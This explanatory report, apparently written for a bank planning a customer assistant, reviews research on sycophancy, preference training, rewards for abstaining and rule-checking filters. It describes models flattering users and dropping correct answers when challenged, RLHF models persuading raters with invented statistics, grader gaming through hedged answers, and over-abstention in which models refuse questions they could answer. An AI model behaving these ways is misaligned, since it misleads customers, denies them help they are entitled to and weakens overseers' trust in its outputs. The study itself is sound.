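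In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When they challenged answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, this reduced accuracy by as much as 27%.

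To see whether human feedback was partly to blame, the team took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data and had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from these labels. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. But raters were also more likely to choose truthful answers, and no single feature changed the probability of an answer being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Under the formula above, even an effect this small can change the model's answers a lot. If raters chose answer A only 56% of the time, training with *β* at 0.1 would raise its share from 30% to 83%.

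The team also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a brief correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. The team made the test deliberately severe by picking each agreeing answer as the best-scoring of 4,096 attempts. Crowd workers, who couldn't look anything up, also preferred the explained corrections overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. For the bank, this suggests that answer B should explain the notice period and tell the customer how to give notice, because a correction without that detail is likely to score below a friendly answer that agrees with the customer.

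Wen and colleagues argued that RLHF teaches models to make wrong answers more convincing. In their main experiment, a small model answered questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and raters had three minutes to decide whether it was right. After RLHF with a general reward model, raters approved 9.4 percentage points more answers, although the model was hardly more accurate. The share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. It rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model built for the task, and from 29.6% to 47.9% in a programming experiment. After training, the model supported some wrong answers with invented statistics, which raters found persuasive.

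These widely quoted figures may be unsound. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for a model to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They did not redo the others, and in a LessWrong version of the critique they stress that they aren't disputing the general idea that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. That idea remains plausible, but the bank shouldn't treat Wen and colleagues' percentages as an estimate of what RLHF would do to its assistant.

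### Whether preference training causes sycophancy

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, cite an OpenAI account that attributes such regressions to giving short-term preference signals too much weight. They also work out when preference training makes a model agree more with a user's false belief. Under light training, agreement increases if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. Under heavy training the highest scores matter most, so a few wrong answers with exceptionally high scores can decide the outcome even if the typical wrong answer scores badly.

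They checked this with many questions in which the user suggested something false, generating 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user for each question. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest. That may explain Sharma and colleagues' mixed results with the Claude 2 reward model. Using it in reinforcement learning increased some kinds of sycophancy, but using it to pick the best of up to 32 answers reduced others.

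Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false claim. The penalty is just large enough to stop training from making agreement more common. In the savings example it is 0.6, which cancels A's advantage and keeps its share at 30%. The bank would need software that reliably detects agreement and someone who knows that the customer's claim is false. Even then, 30% of customers would get the wrong answer, because the penalty only stops that share from growing. Starting from a model that rarely gives answer A helps more. If supplying the product terms cuts A's share to 1%, training with *β* at 0.5 raises it to only about 3%.

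Preference training isn't the only source of the problem. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of models from five families, saved at different stages of training. They found two separate behaviours:

- **Deferring to a claim in the question** was already present in every base model. A professor's opinion moved the models more than that of a stranger who is usually wrong, before any human had rated an answer.
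- **Giving up a correct answer when the user objects** was mostly absent from base models, but every later version did it, including those that had only been through SFT.

DPO reduced the second behaviour in the Tülu 3 family, but in the OLMo 2 family it grew through SFT, DPO and the final stage. Preference training can evidently increase or reduce the behaviour, and Yao and colleagues can't say which part of the training causes the difference. They used multiple-choice questions and mostly models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, so larger models that reason before answering may behave differently.

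In their results, when a suggested wrong answer came with the question, the trained models followed it on 12% to 52% of the questions they could otherwise answer. When the same sentence came as a reply to the model's correct answer, they followed it on 61% to 100%. A test that asks each question once would miss most of this, so the bank should have testers object to correct answers, for example by insisting that a friend withdrew his savings the same day. It should also write down exactly what it counted as giving in, because rates measured in different ways can't be compared. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identified five ways in which researchers measure sycophancy.

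### Ranking answers by their accuracy

A company can keep preference training but choose the preferred answer by accuracy, with staff or software checking the claims in each answer. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) cites Tian and colleagues (2023) and FLAME (2024) as earlier uses of DPO to improve factuality. Its own DPO method samples ten answers to each prompt from the model, scores them with an automatic fact-checker called VeriScore, and pairs better answers with worse ones, producing 3,700 pairs.

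Preference training has an advantage over SFT when both answers in a pair come from the model itself, because it mostly favours some things the model can already say over others. *FLAME*, by Lin, Gao and colleagues, reports that training a model on more factual answers doesn't necessarily make it more factual, probably because some of the facts are new to it.

*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of DPO that corrects raters' preferences for false answers. The method starts with ordinary preference pairs and labels each answer as factual or not. If raters chose a false answer over a true one, it swaps them so that training favours the true one. It also puts extra weight on pairs in which only one answer is factual, and works like standard DPO on the rest. On the open-weight model Qwen3-8B, the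 hallucination rate fell from 42.4% to 8.4%. The method beat standard DPO on all seven models tested, which had 1 to 14 billion parameters.

So the weakness lies mainly in the ratings, and better ones can fix much of it. But *Learning to Reason for Factuality* warns that factual answers tend to be shorter because they leave out doubtful statements, and that DPO can therefore train a model to give much shorter answers. An assistant that says only "Yes, you can withdraw your savings" makes fewer checkable claims than one that explains the notice period, but it misleads the customer more. The bank should therefore pair answers of similar length and count omissions of important terms as errors. As with SFT examples, it should also keep the product terms in the prompt.

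### Who should rate the answers

**Crowd workers** are the cheapest people to hire. They can judge whether an answer is clear and polite, but they are poor judges of facts they can't check. Wen and colleagues paid experienced readers $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one, and the readers misjudged more than 40% of the answers even before the model was trained with RLHF. At those rates, 5,000 comparisons would cost the bank between $7,500 and $15,000, plus a data firm's fee for organising the work.

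Bank staff can check an answer against the product terms and spot a sentence that amounts to investment advice. At five minutes each, 5,000 comparisons take about 420 hours, or 1,250 hours if three people rate every pair. Wen and colleagues note that careful expert rating without a time limit is too expensive for large-scale training. The bank can limit the cost by sending staff only the comparisons that depend on a fact or a rule, and having crowd workers judge tone.

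Customers may be the worst choice for rating answers to factual questions, even though their ratings are free. A customer who believes that savings are always available has an obvious reason to give a thumbs-up to an answer that agrees. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that a model becomes more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. They haven't tested this, but a company loses little by having different people write the prompts and rate the answers.

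AI models can apply a written standard to thousands of comparisons without getting tired. Anthropic trained Claude 2 with human ratings for helpfulness and AI ratings for harmlessness. Shapira and colleagues think their analysis supports using feedback based on explicit rules or AI oversight to avoid inheriting raters' biases. However, an AI rater may have learned the same biases from earlier human feedback. Sharma and colleagues found a simple partial remedy. When they added a user's request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation, the Claude 2 reward model picked less sycophantic answers. The bank should give an AI rater the relevant product terms and rules, and have staff check a sample of its choices, as they would for a judge model.

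Raters need clear instructions about uncertainty. Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to reward humility, and they suspect this is partly why InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions with a clear answer. A better instruction for the bank would depend on whether the passage contains the answer. If it does, raters should prefer a direct reply to a hedge or a handover. If it doesn't, they should prefer a handover to any guess.

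Raters' choices determine how confident the model has to be for an answer to score higher, on average, than a handover. Suppose raters prefer a right answer to a handover three times out of four, and a handover to a wrong answer nine times out of ten. The score gaps are ln 3, or 1.1, and ln 9, or 2.2. A guess that is right with probability *p* then has the higher average score if 1.1*p* > 2.2(1 − *p*), or *p* above 67%. Even if raters reject the wrong answer 99 times out of 100, the threshold rises to only 81%, which is far too low for loan terms. If they can't tell wrong answers from right ones, guessing always scores higher than a handover. An automatic grader lets the company set the penalty for a wrong answer directly.

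Raters will also disagree. Ouyang and colleagues' raters agreed 72.6% of the time. If every comparison had one correct choice and raters made independent mistakes, each rater would be right about 84% of the time and a majority of three about 93%. Real mistakes aren't independent, because raters who share a liking for agreeable answers will make the same mistakes, and a vote won't correct them. The bank should therefore look at why raters disagree and put only disputes about taste to a vote. The product terms can settle a dispute about a fact. A dispute about a rule usually means that the rule is unclear, and the compliance department should rewrite it.

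The amount of computation depends on the method. For the largest InstructGPT model, RLHF took about twelve times as much as SFT, though still under 2% of what GPT-3's pretraining took. DPO doesn't require training a reward model or generating new answers during training, so it is more practical for a company of the bank's size. If the bank tries it, a sensible first set would be a few thousand pairs of answers about tone and handovers, where staff have already checked that both answers are true.

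## Reinforcement learning with a grader that accepts "I don't know"

In the earlier example, even with very strict raters, a model scored better by guessing than by abstaining when it was more than 81% sure. With an automatic grader, the bank can set that threshold itself by giving different scores to right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model to score well. Small models trained this way have made far fewer false statements, but some have stopped answering almost entirely.

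### Why guessing pays and how a penalty changes that

A common grader gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Kalai and colleagues compare this to an exam where a wrong answer scores the same as a blank, so a student who doesn't know the answer should still guess. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Most popular benchmarks use this scoring, so a developer who picks the model with the highest score will tend to get one that guesses.

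Kalai and colleagues give an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores two points higher, even though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

The remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*c*. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns on average

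*p* − *c*(1 − *p*)

This is above zero only if *p* > *c*/(1 + *c*). With *c* = 1 the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, with *c* = 3 when more than 75% sure, and with *c* = 9 when more than 90% sure.

The bank should set *c* to the number of right answers it would give up to prevent one wrong one. It might choose 1 for opening hours and 9 for loan terms. Some researchers instead fix the reward at +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and vary the reward for abstaining, *r*. The threshold is then (1 + *r*)/2, so *r* = 0.5 has the same effect as *c* = 3.

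A company could also skip the training and state the scoring rule in the prompt. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 all four had negative scores, so a model that declined every question would have scored higher. The models did better when each wrote two answers and abstained if the answers disagreed. The bank could use that check today, though it takes three calls to the model for each question instead of one.

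### How training uses the score

Most studies of trained abstention use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the grader scores each one. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

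Suppose the model has to say what a card payment in Lisbon costs, without the fee schedule. One of its four answers gives the right fee, two give wrong fees, and one passes the customer to staff. A two-way reward gives +1 to the right answer and −1 to everything else, while a three-way reward gives the handover 0:

| Answer | Two-way reward | Advantage | Three-way reward | Advantage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
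| Right fee (2.75%) | +1 | +1.73 | +1 | +1.51 |
| Wrong fee (2.5%) | −1 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |
| Wrong fee (3%) | −1 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |
| Handover | −1 | −0.58 | 0 | +0.30 |

The two-way reward discourages the handover as much as a wrong fee. The three-way reward encourages it, because the handover scored above the group's average of −0.25. If the model had given two right fees and one wrong one, the handover would have scored below average, with an advantage of −0.30. Training therefore teaches the model to hand over questions it usually gets wrong and answer those it usually gets right, as a 50% threshold requires.

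Reinforcement learning with a two-way reward, which grades answers only as right or wrong, tends to eliminate abstention. A bank that gives a cloud vendor's tuning service such a grader should expect this. Song, Shi and Zhao named a 2025 paper after the problem, *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports it in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, trained on a set of factual questions called NaturalQuestions. Right answers rose from 38.7% to 56.3% and wrong ones fell from 55.3% to 43.7%, but abstentions fell from 6% to zero.

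### What TruthRL achieved

The best-known test of the three-way reward is by Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*. The team, from Meta and two universities, trained models on factual questions from a benchmark called CRAG, then tested them on CRAG and three other question sets. They compared the result with several other methods, including R-Tuning, which they ran as SFT with "I don't know" as the target answer for questions the model couldn't answer. These are averages for Llama 3.1 8B, with abstentions making up the rest:

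| Method | Right, no documents | Wrong, no documents | Right, with documents | Wrong, with documents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Prompting only | 32.1% | 53.1% | 37.7% | 54.1% |
| SFT | 24.8% | 75.2% | 41.1% | 58.9% |
| RLHF | 20.7% | 57.8% | 42.9% | 49.6% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 40.1% | 48.8% |
| GRPO, two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 52.2% | 47.7% |
| TruthRL (GRPO, three-way reward) | 31.0% | 20.5% | 44.4% | 18.8% |

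"Wrong" here means factually wrong, even in the tests with retrieved documents, so the figures don't measure how often the model departed from those documents.

Without documents, TruthRL cut wrong answers by more than 30 points and lost only about one point of right answers. R-Tuning also reduced wrong answers, but it lost more than a third of the right ones. With documents, TruthRL removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers and gave more right ones than prompting. The two-way reward produced 7.8 points more right answers than TruthRL, but also 28.9 points more wrong ones. TruthRL is the better choice for the bank if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about a quarter of the benefit from a right one.

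The model also learned to distinguish questions it could answer from those it couldn't. On a set of hard CRAG questions that almost no method got right, it abstained 84.5% of the time, while the models trained with SFT or a two-way reward got nearly all of them wrong. On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, it abstained on only 2.7% and got 84.6% right. The R-Tuning model abstained on 91.3% of them, although the untrained model could solve most of them. An assistant trained with R-Tuning to be cautious about fee questions might similarly refuse to explain what a savings account is.

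DPO, which would be easier for the bank to run, did much worse in the tests with documents, leaving wrong answers at 51.1%. Repeating it with fresh pairs of answers lowered them to 31.7% after three rounds, but a fourth round raised them to 42.8%. DPO learns from a fixed file of answers, whereas GRPO grades the model's current answers throughout training, so it can correct the model when it starts to guess too much or say "I don't know" too often.

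Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. The last two columns below score the results on CRAG in percentage points, first with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer and then with a penalty of 3:

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, *c* = 1 | Score, *c* = 3 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
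| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | +3.1 |

They conclude that a reward of zero for "I don't know" works best, but their score uses a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 3, the model they trained to a 75% threshold scores higher. No single reward is best for every company, so the bank should choose its penalty first and train with that.

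### When a model stops answering

Small changes in the reward can have very large effects. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions with four different rewards for abstaining:

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite 2B: right | Granite 2B: abstained | Qwen 4B: right | Qwen 4B: abstained |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
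| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% | 0% | 60.6% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 7% | 60.0% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0% | 78% | 55.7% | 16% |
| +0.3 | 65% | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 41% |

Before training, with no option to abstain, IBM's Granite got 46.8% right and Alibaba's Qwen 67.5%. Granite largely stopped answering once the threshold rose above its average accuracy. Qwen's average was above every threshold in the table, and it kept answering most questions. The test had only about 100 questions, so this pattern could be a coincidence, but it fits a theory of why collapse happens.

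The theory comes from Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. Training changes a model's general readiness to answer as well as its readiness on particular questions. If answering everything loses points on average, the quickest way to improve the score is to answer less often overall, including on questions the model knows. Recovery is then slow because the push from the reward is proportional to *s*(1 − *s*), where *s* is the probability that the model answers. This product is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand. The penalty for drifting from the starting model, which should pull it back, shrinks by the same factor.

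The researchers tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen, using a mix of questions it mostly knew and questions it mostly didn't. On 500 questions it could answer, its median probability of answering fell from almost 100% to under 1% within ten training steps, in all three runs. When they forced it to answer, it still got 94% to 97% right. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, the collapse didn't happen. A 7-billion-parameter model, which they trained once, also collapsed within ten steps. It stayed that way for about 6,000 steps and then partly recovered.

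The theory also predicts that the average reward rises towards zero during a collapse, so anyone who watches only that curve will think training is going well. The bank should instead track how often the model declines questions it answered correctly before training.

Che and colleagues deliberately chose a mixture on which answering everything would lose points, and they reduced the decision to answer to a single token. Their runs show that collapse can happen, but not how common it is in ordinary training. They suggest that TruthRL avoided it because its questions, some of which came with documents, may have been easier on average. The bank can check its own training set before training. If the assistant gets 80% of the questions right and *c* is 9, answering everything earns 0.8 − 9 × 0.2, or −1 point per question, which risks collapse. If most prompts include the right passage and accuracy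 is 95%, answering everything earns +0.5.

Training can also fail if the model almost never abstains to begin with. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite said "I don't know" only 0.03% of the time, so the reward had almost no abstentions to reinforce. After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, it got more problems right but still never abstained. Jha and colleagues addressed this by first running SFT on data in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.5, the model abstained on 39% of the problems and its wrong answers fell to 26%, but it got only 35% right. With their version of R-Tuning, in which about 60% of the SFT answers were abstentions, it got only 21.3% right. For the bank, a clear instruction in the prompt and a small share of handover examples would be a safer start.

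### Adjusting the reward to each question

A fixed reward for abstaining is the same whether the model nearly always gets a question right or has never got it right. Gao and colleagues found that this matters most early in training, when many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstentions always score higher in those groups, so training pushes the model to abstain before it has learned which questions it can answer. They call this the abstention trap.

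Their method, KARL, makes the reward for abstaining depend on the other answers in the group. If at least one is right, an abstention earns −1, the same as a wrong answer. If none is right, it earns +1. Training starts with the two-way reward on part of the data, so that the model first learns to answer as much as it can. On NaturalQuestions, KARL's Llama model got 42.7% right and 16.7% wrong, against 34.9% and 11.5% with TruthRL's reward. On biomedical questions that weren't in the training data, the figures were 57.7% and 9.5%, against 39.0% and 4.0%.

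KARL is less cautious than TruthRL, which isn't always an improvement. On NaturalQuestions, its share of right answers is 7.8 points higher and its share of wrong answers is 5.2 points higher, which is better overall only if *c* is below 1.5. On the biomedical questions, the limit is 3.4. TruthRL's reward is therefore the better choice on both sets for a bank that sets *c* at 9 for loan terms.

The reason is KARL's rule. Suppose the model writes eight responses and seven of them attempt an answer. The eighth does better on average by abstaining only if the model's chance of being right is below about 20%. Above that, one of the other seven will probably be right, and the abstention then loses a point. This threshold is sensible for a quiz but very low for a bank.

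*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes a smaller adjustment. It keeps TruthRL's rewards and adds 1 − 2*p* to the advantage of each abstention, where *p* is the share of the group's attempted answers that were right. In the Lisbon group, *p* is one-third, so the handover's advantage rises from 0.30 to about 0.63. If two fees were right and one wrong, the advantage would fall from −0.30 to about −0.63. *TIAR* keeps the 50% threshold but encourages abstention more strongly below that level and discourages it more strongly above.

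The evidence that this helps is thin. TIAR's decisions about when to abstain were better than TruthRL's on 17 of 31 test sets, but if the two methods were equally good, a result at least that favourable would occur by chance more than a third of the time. Pan and colleagues trained each model only once, and a weaker version of the same adjustment made both abstention and accuracy much worse. Their report is more useful for estimating how much data and computing the training needs. It used 656 questions and took less than seven hours on 16 data-centre chips.

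*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) addresses models that search for information before they answer. It describes a reward for refusing that is larger when the model is less likely to be right, minus a penalty that changes during training to prevent collapse.

### Different thresholds for different questions

The bank wants a low threshold for opening hours and a high one for loan terms, but it would rather not train two models. It could train one model to follow a threshold stated in the prompt. Wu and colleagues tried this with GRPO, but their model's hallucination rate barely changed with the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

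In a group with three wrong fees and one handover, *c* = 1 gives scores of −1, −1, −1 and 0, and the advantages are −0.58 for each wrong fee and +1.73 for the handover. With *c* = 9 the wrong fees score −9, but the standard deviation is also nine times larger, so the advantages are the same. The size of the penalty affects the advantages only in groups that contain a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention, and these were rare in training. Che and colleagues reached a similar result independently. Once a model has nearly stopped answering, every penalty has the same effect in GRPO as a penalty of 1. A bank that chose *c* = 4.5, for a threshold of 82%, would then be training its model towards a threshold of 50%.

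He and colleagues subtract the average but don't divide by the standard deviation, so a penalty of 9 affects training nine times as strongly as a penalty of 1. To keep the highest thresholds from dominating, they also gradually shrink all the rewards at those thresholds, which leaves the thresholds unchanged. As they raised the requested accuracy from 10% to 90%, the share of questions on which a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model abstained rose from about 19% to about 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still well short of the requested 90%.

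The shortfall was largest on questions about obscure facts, where the bank most needs caution. On HotpotQA, which was also in the training data, a larger 30-billion-parameter model missed the requested accuracy by an average of about one point. On a version of SimpleQA, it missed by 37 points. A model would miss by about that much if it were right on 9% of the questions it answered, whatever accuracy the prompt requested. It would have earned a higher score by declining every question. To follow a threshold, a model must be able to estimate how likely it is to be right, and this model evidently couldn't do that for obscure facts.

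Che and colleagues propose leaving the decision to software. During training the model answers every question and gives a confidence *k* between 0 and 1. Its score is

2*Y* + 1 − (*Y* − *k*)²

where *Y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term makes it best to report the true chance of being right. The 2*Y* term is necessary because, without it, a model could earn full marks by always answering wrongly and reporting a confidence of zero. When the assistant is in use, software passes the customer to staff if *k* is below the bank's threshold.

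In their tests this avoided the collapse. The 1.5-billion-parameter model went from answering 47% of the questions to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The confidence scores came from a small extra component that read the model's internal state, so the bank would need access to the weights. Scores that a model writes as text can be too coarse for this purpose. One model that He and colleagues tested used only multiples of 0.1, so it couldn't separate 90% from 95%. The design still suits a bank well, because the compliance department could raise the threshold for loan terms in minutes without retraining.

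### How mistakes in the grader change what the model learns

The model learns from the grader's score, so the threshold applies to the chance that the grader will accept an answer, rather than the chance that the answer is right. If the grader wrongly rejects one right answer in ten and *c* is 9, even a model that always states the right fee scores only 0.9 − 9 × 0.1 = 0 on average, the same as if it handed over every customer.

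Wei and colleagues saw something like this when they replaced their judge model with simple matching rules. The trained model had the lowest hallucination rate in the study, with 3.6% wrong answers, but it gave almost no right answers and abstained on nearly everything else. The rules presumably rejected right answers that were worded differently from the reference.

A grader that wrongly accepts answers has the opposite effect. With *c* = 1, a model that knows nothing still scores better by guessing than by saying "I don't know" if it can find a style of wrong answer that the grader accepts more than half the time. With *c* = 9, the grader would have to accept such answers more than 90% of the time, so a high penalty gives some protection. Vague answers are the obvious risk. A lenient judge model might accept "It's usually around 2.75%, though it can be closer to 3%" because it covers several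 possible fees. Che and colleagues limit their claims to grading by ordinary software because a judge that gives credit for hedging weakens the incentive to report confidence honestly. The judge that Pan and colleagues used had agreed with human markers only 82.3% of the time in an earlier check.

For fees, the bank can write a grader in ordinary code. It should accept "2.75%", "2.75 per cent" and "£2.75 on every £100", and count any reply that gives two different fees as wrong. It should count a handover as an abstention only if the assistant actually passed the customer on and didn't quote a fee first. After training, staff should read a sample of the highest-scoring answers and have a different judge mark the test. TruthRL passed a check of this kind when judge models from Meta, Alibaba and Google each marked its answers on CRAG and found between 18.2% and 20.2% of them wrong.

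### Long answers and larger models

These experiments mostly scored short answers that were either right or wrong as a whole. A bank's reply often contains several statements. If it contains five and the model is 97% sure of each, the chance that all five are right is 0.97⁵, or about 86%. With *c* = 9 and one score for the whole reply, training would push the model to hand the customer over, even though every statement is above the 90% threshold.

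Scoring each statement separately would let the model drop a doubtful detail and keep the rest. But it would also reward very short replies, a problem that *Learning to Reason for Factuality* found with DPO. To prevent this, the grader would need a list of what a good reply must include, such as the thirty days' notice, and would have to deduct points for each omission. The bank could take most of that list from the handling contracts it wrote for its tests.

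The benefit may also be smaller for larger models, which make fewer mistakes to begin with. TruthRL reduced wrong answers from 54.1% to 18.8% on the 8-billion-parameter Llama with documents, but only from 28.6% to 21.0% on a 70-billion-parameter one. GPT-5 gave more wrong answers to the same questions than the trained Llama (28.3%), but also more right ones (about 65%, compared with about 51%). None of these studies trained a 2026 frontier model.

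Frontier models already differ widely in how readily they abstain. With a penalty of 9, Claude Fable 5.1 would score about −1.3 points per question and Gemini 4 Carbon about +0.14, based on their AA-Omniscience results. A bank that cares most about avoiding false statements might gain more from switching models than from training its current one, and it can check by testing both models on its own questions.

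## Enforcing company rules with prompts and filters

Whichever model the bank chooses, its original training will not have covered the bank's ban on investment advice. Most companies enforce such rules without further training, by putting them in the system prompt and adding software that checks the model's inputs and outputs. Tests of these measures have produced both alarming and reassuring figures for what looks like the same task, largely because researchers counted different things as failures.

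### The path of a request

A customer might ask how much notice she must give to withdraw £20,000, and whether the money would do better in an index fund. Her message can pass through five layers.

An input filter checks her message first. If she had reported a payment she didn't make, the filter could have sent her straight to the fraud team before the assistant replied. Her actual question is harder for a filter that can only allow or block messages. Blocking it would keep her from learning the notice period, but allowing it would leave the assistant to handle the part about the index fund.

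The assistant then receives her message with the system prompt, which contains the rules and can include an instruction to answer the first half and decline the second. Retrieval adds the product terms. The choice of documents affects compliance as well as accuracy, because an assistant is less likely to recommend a fund if the bank keeps fund brochures out of the search index.

Next, an answer check screens the draft before the customer sees it. It can compare the draft with the rules, the retrieved documents, or both, and send it back for rewriting. The last layer is a staff member, who takes over when the rules require it or when the other layers can't produce an acceptable answer.

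### Filters that read written rules

A conventional filter infers what is allowed from thousands of examples labelled by people instead of being given written rules, so adding a rule requires new examples and more training. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an alternative that takes a written set of rules and the text to check, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. If the compliance department rewrites a rule, the filter can apply the new wording to the next message. OpenAI developed the approach for internal use, rewarding a model for matching human experts' verdicts, and then released two open-weight versions.

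OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) counts a test text as correctly labelled only if the filter got every rule in the set right. By that measure, the larger version labelled 46.3% of texts correctly and the smaller one 43.6%, about the same as GPT-5 with reasoning (43.2%). Accuracy on each rule can be much higher. If there were ten rules and the mistakes were independent, 46% overall would mean about 93% on each rule.

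OpenAI acknowledges that a conventional filter trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than the reasoning model, and that reasoning takes time and computing power. In its own products, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the texts that need attention, and the reasoning model reviews only those. Even so, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of the total computing in some launches.

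*DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) describes smaller filters from the University of Maryland and the bank Capital One. The team trained them on simulated conversations, each paired with a set of rules, and on existing safety data. The filters can give a quick verdict or reason first, and they can explain which rule an answer broke so that the assistant can fix the mistake. The test set has 543 conversations with a median of ten rules each, and many of the rules are far from ordinary safety concerns.

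A filter can accept written rules without applying them, though. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested this in two ways in *LPG*. When they changed the order of the rules, which shouldn't matter, the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter DynaGuard fell from 81.7% to 74.2%. They also took texts that broke a rule and deleted that rule from the list, which made "allowed" the correct verdict. DynaGuard gave that verdict only 36% of the time, compared with 64% for Qwen3-4B, a general model half its size, and 82% when Qwen3-4B reasoned first. DynaGuard had apparently learned what violations tend to look like. If the bank lifted its ban on discussing competitors, such a filter might keep enforcing it.

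Li and colleagues built their own filter, LPG, to fix this. They trained it on rule lists that kept changing, and made it name the rule behind each violation. It does most of its reasoning in ten internal steps that it never writes out as text, which saves time:

| Filter | Accuracy, first test | Accuracy, harder test | Average time per check |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.7% | 71.8% | 1.3 seconds |
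| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 77.3% | 65.0% | 8.4 seconds |
| LPG-4B | 96.9% | 72.2% | 0.7 seconds |

The harder test shuffles the rules and includes cases with the broken rule removed. LPG's training data came partly from the same sources as both tests, so its 96.9% score probably overstates its performance. It barely beat DynaGuard on the harder test. On a set of rules for web agents that was new to LPG, the general model GPT-4o did better than LPG and the smaller DynaGuard.

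Later filters take similar approaches. *SingGuard* (2026) describes training on the same text under different rules, relabelling it each time so that the filter can't succeed by memorising which texts are bad. In *Jev-Guard* (2026), Hu, Jing and colleagues first pick the relevant rules from a tree, then judge the text against only those. In their tests on AI agents, a permission check cut the average review time per task from 4.8 seconds to 1.3, and they observed no violations.

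The bank can repeat both of Li and colleagues' probes in an afternoon. It should check that shuffling its rules leaves the verdicts unchanged and that deleting a rule changes the verdicts that depend on it.

### What the system prompt achieves

Putting company rules in the system prompt seems to work well on direct requests. In *PLURALISTICBEHAVIORSUITE*, Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues (2025) wrote rules for 300 invented business uses in 30 industries and tested 1,100 prohibitions that a judge model could check from the conversation alone. Without the rules in the prompt, six models clearly broke them in 10% to 19% of answers. With the rules, they did so in 0.2% to 3.9% of answers, or 1.2% to 12.4% counting borderline violations.

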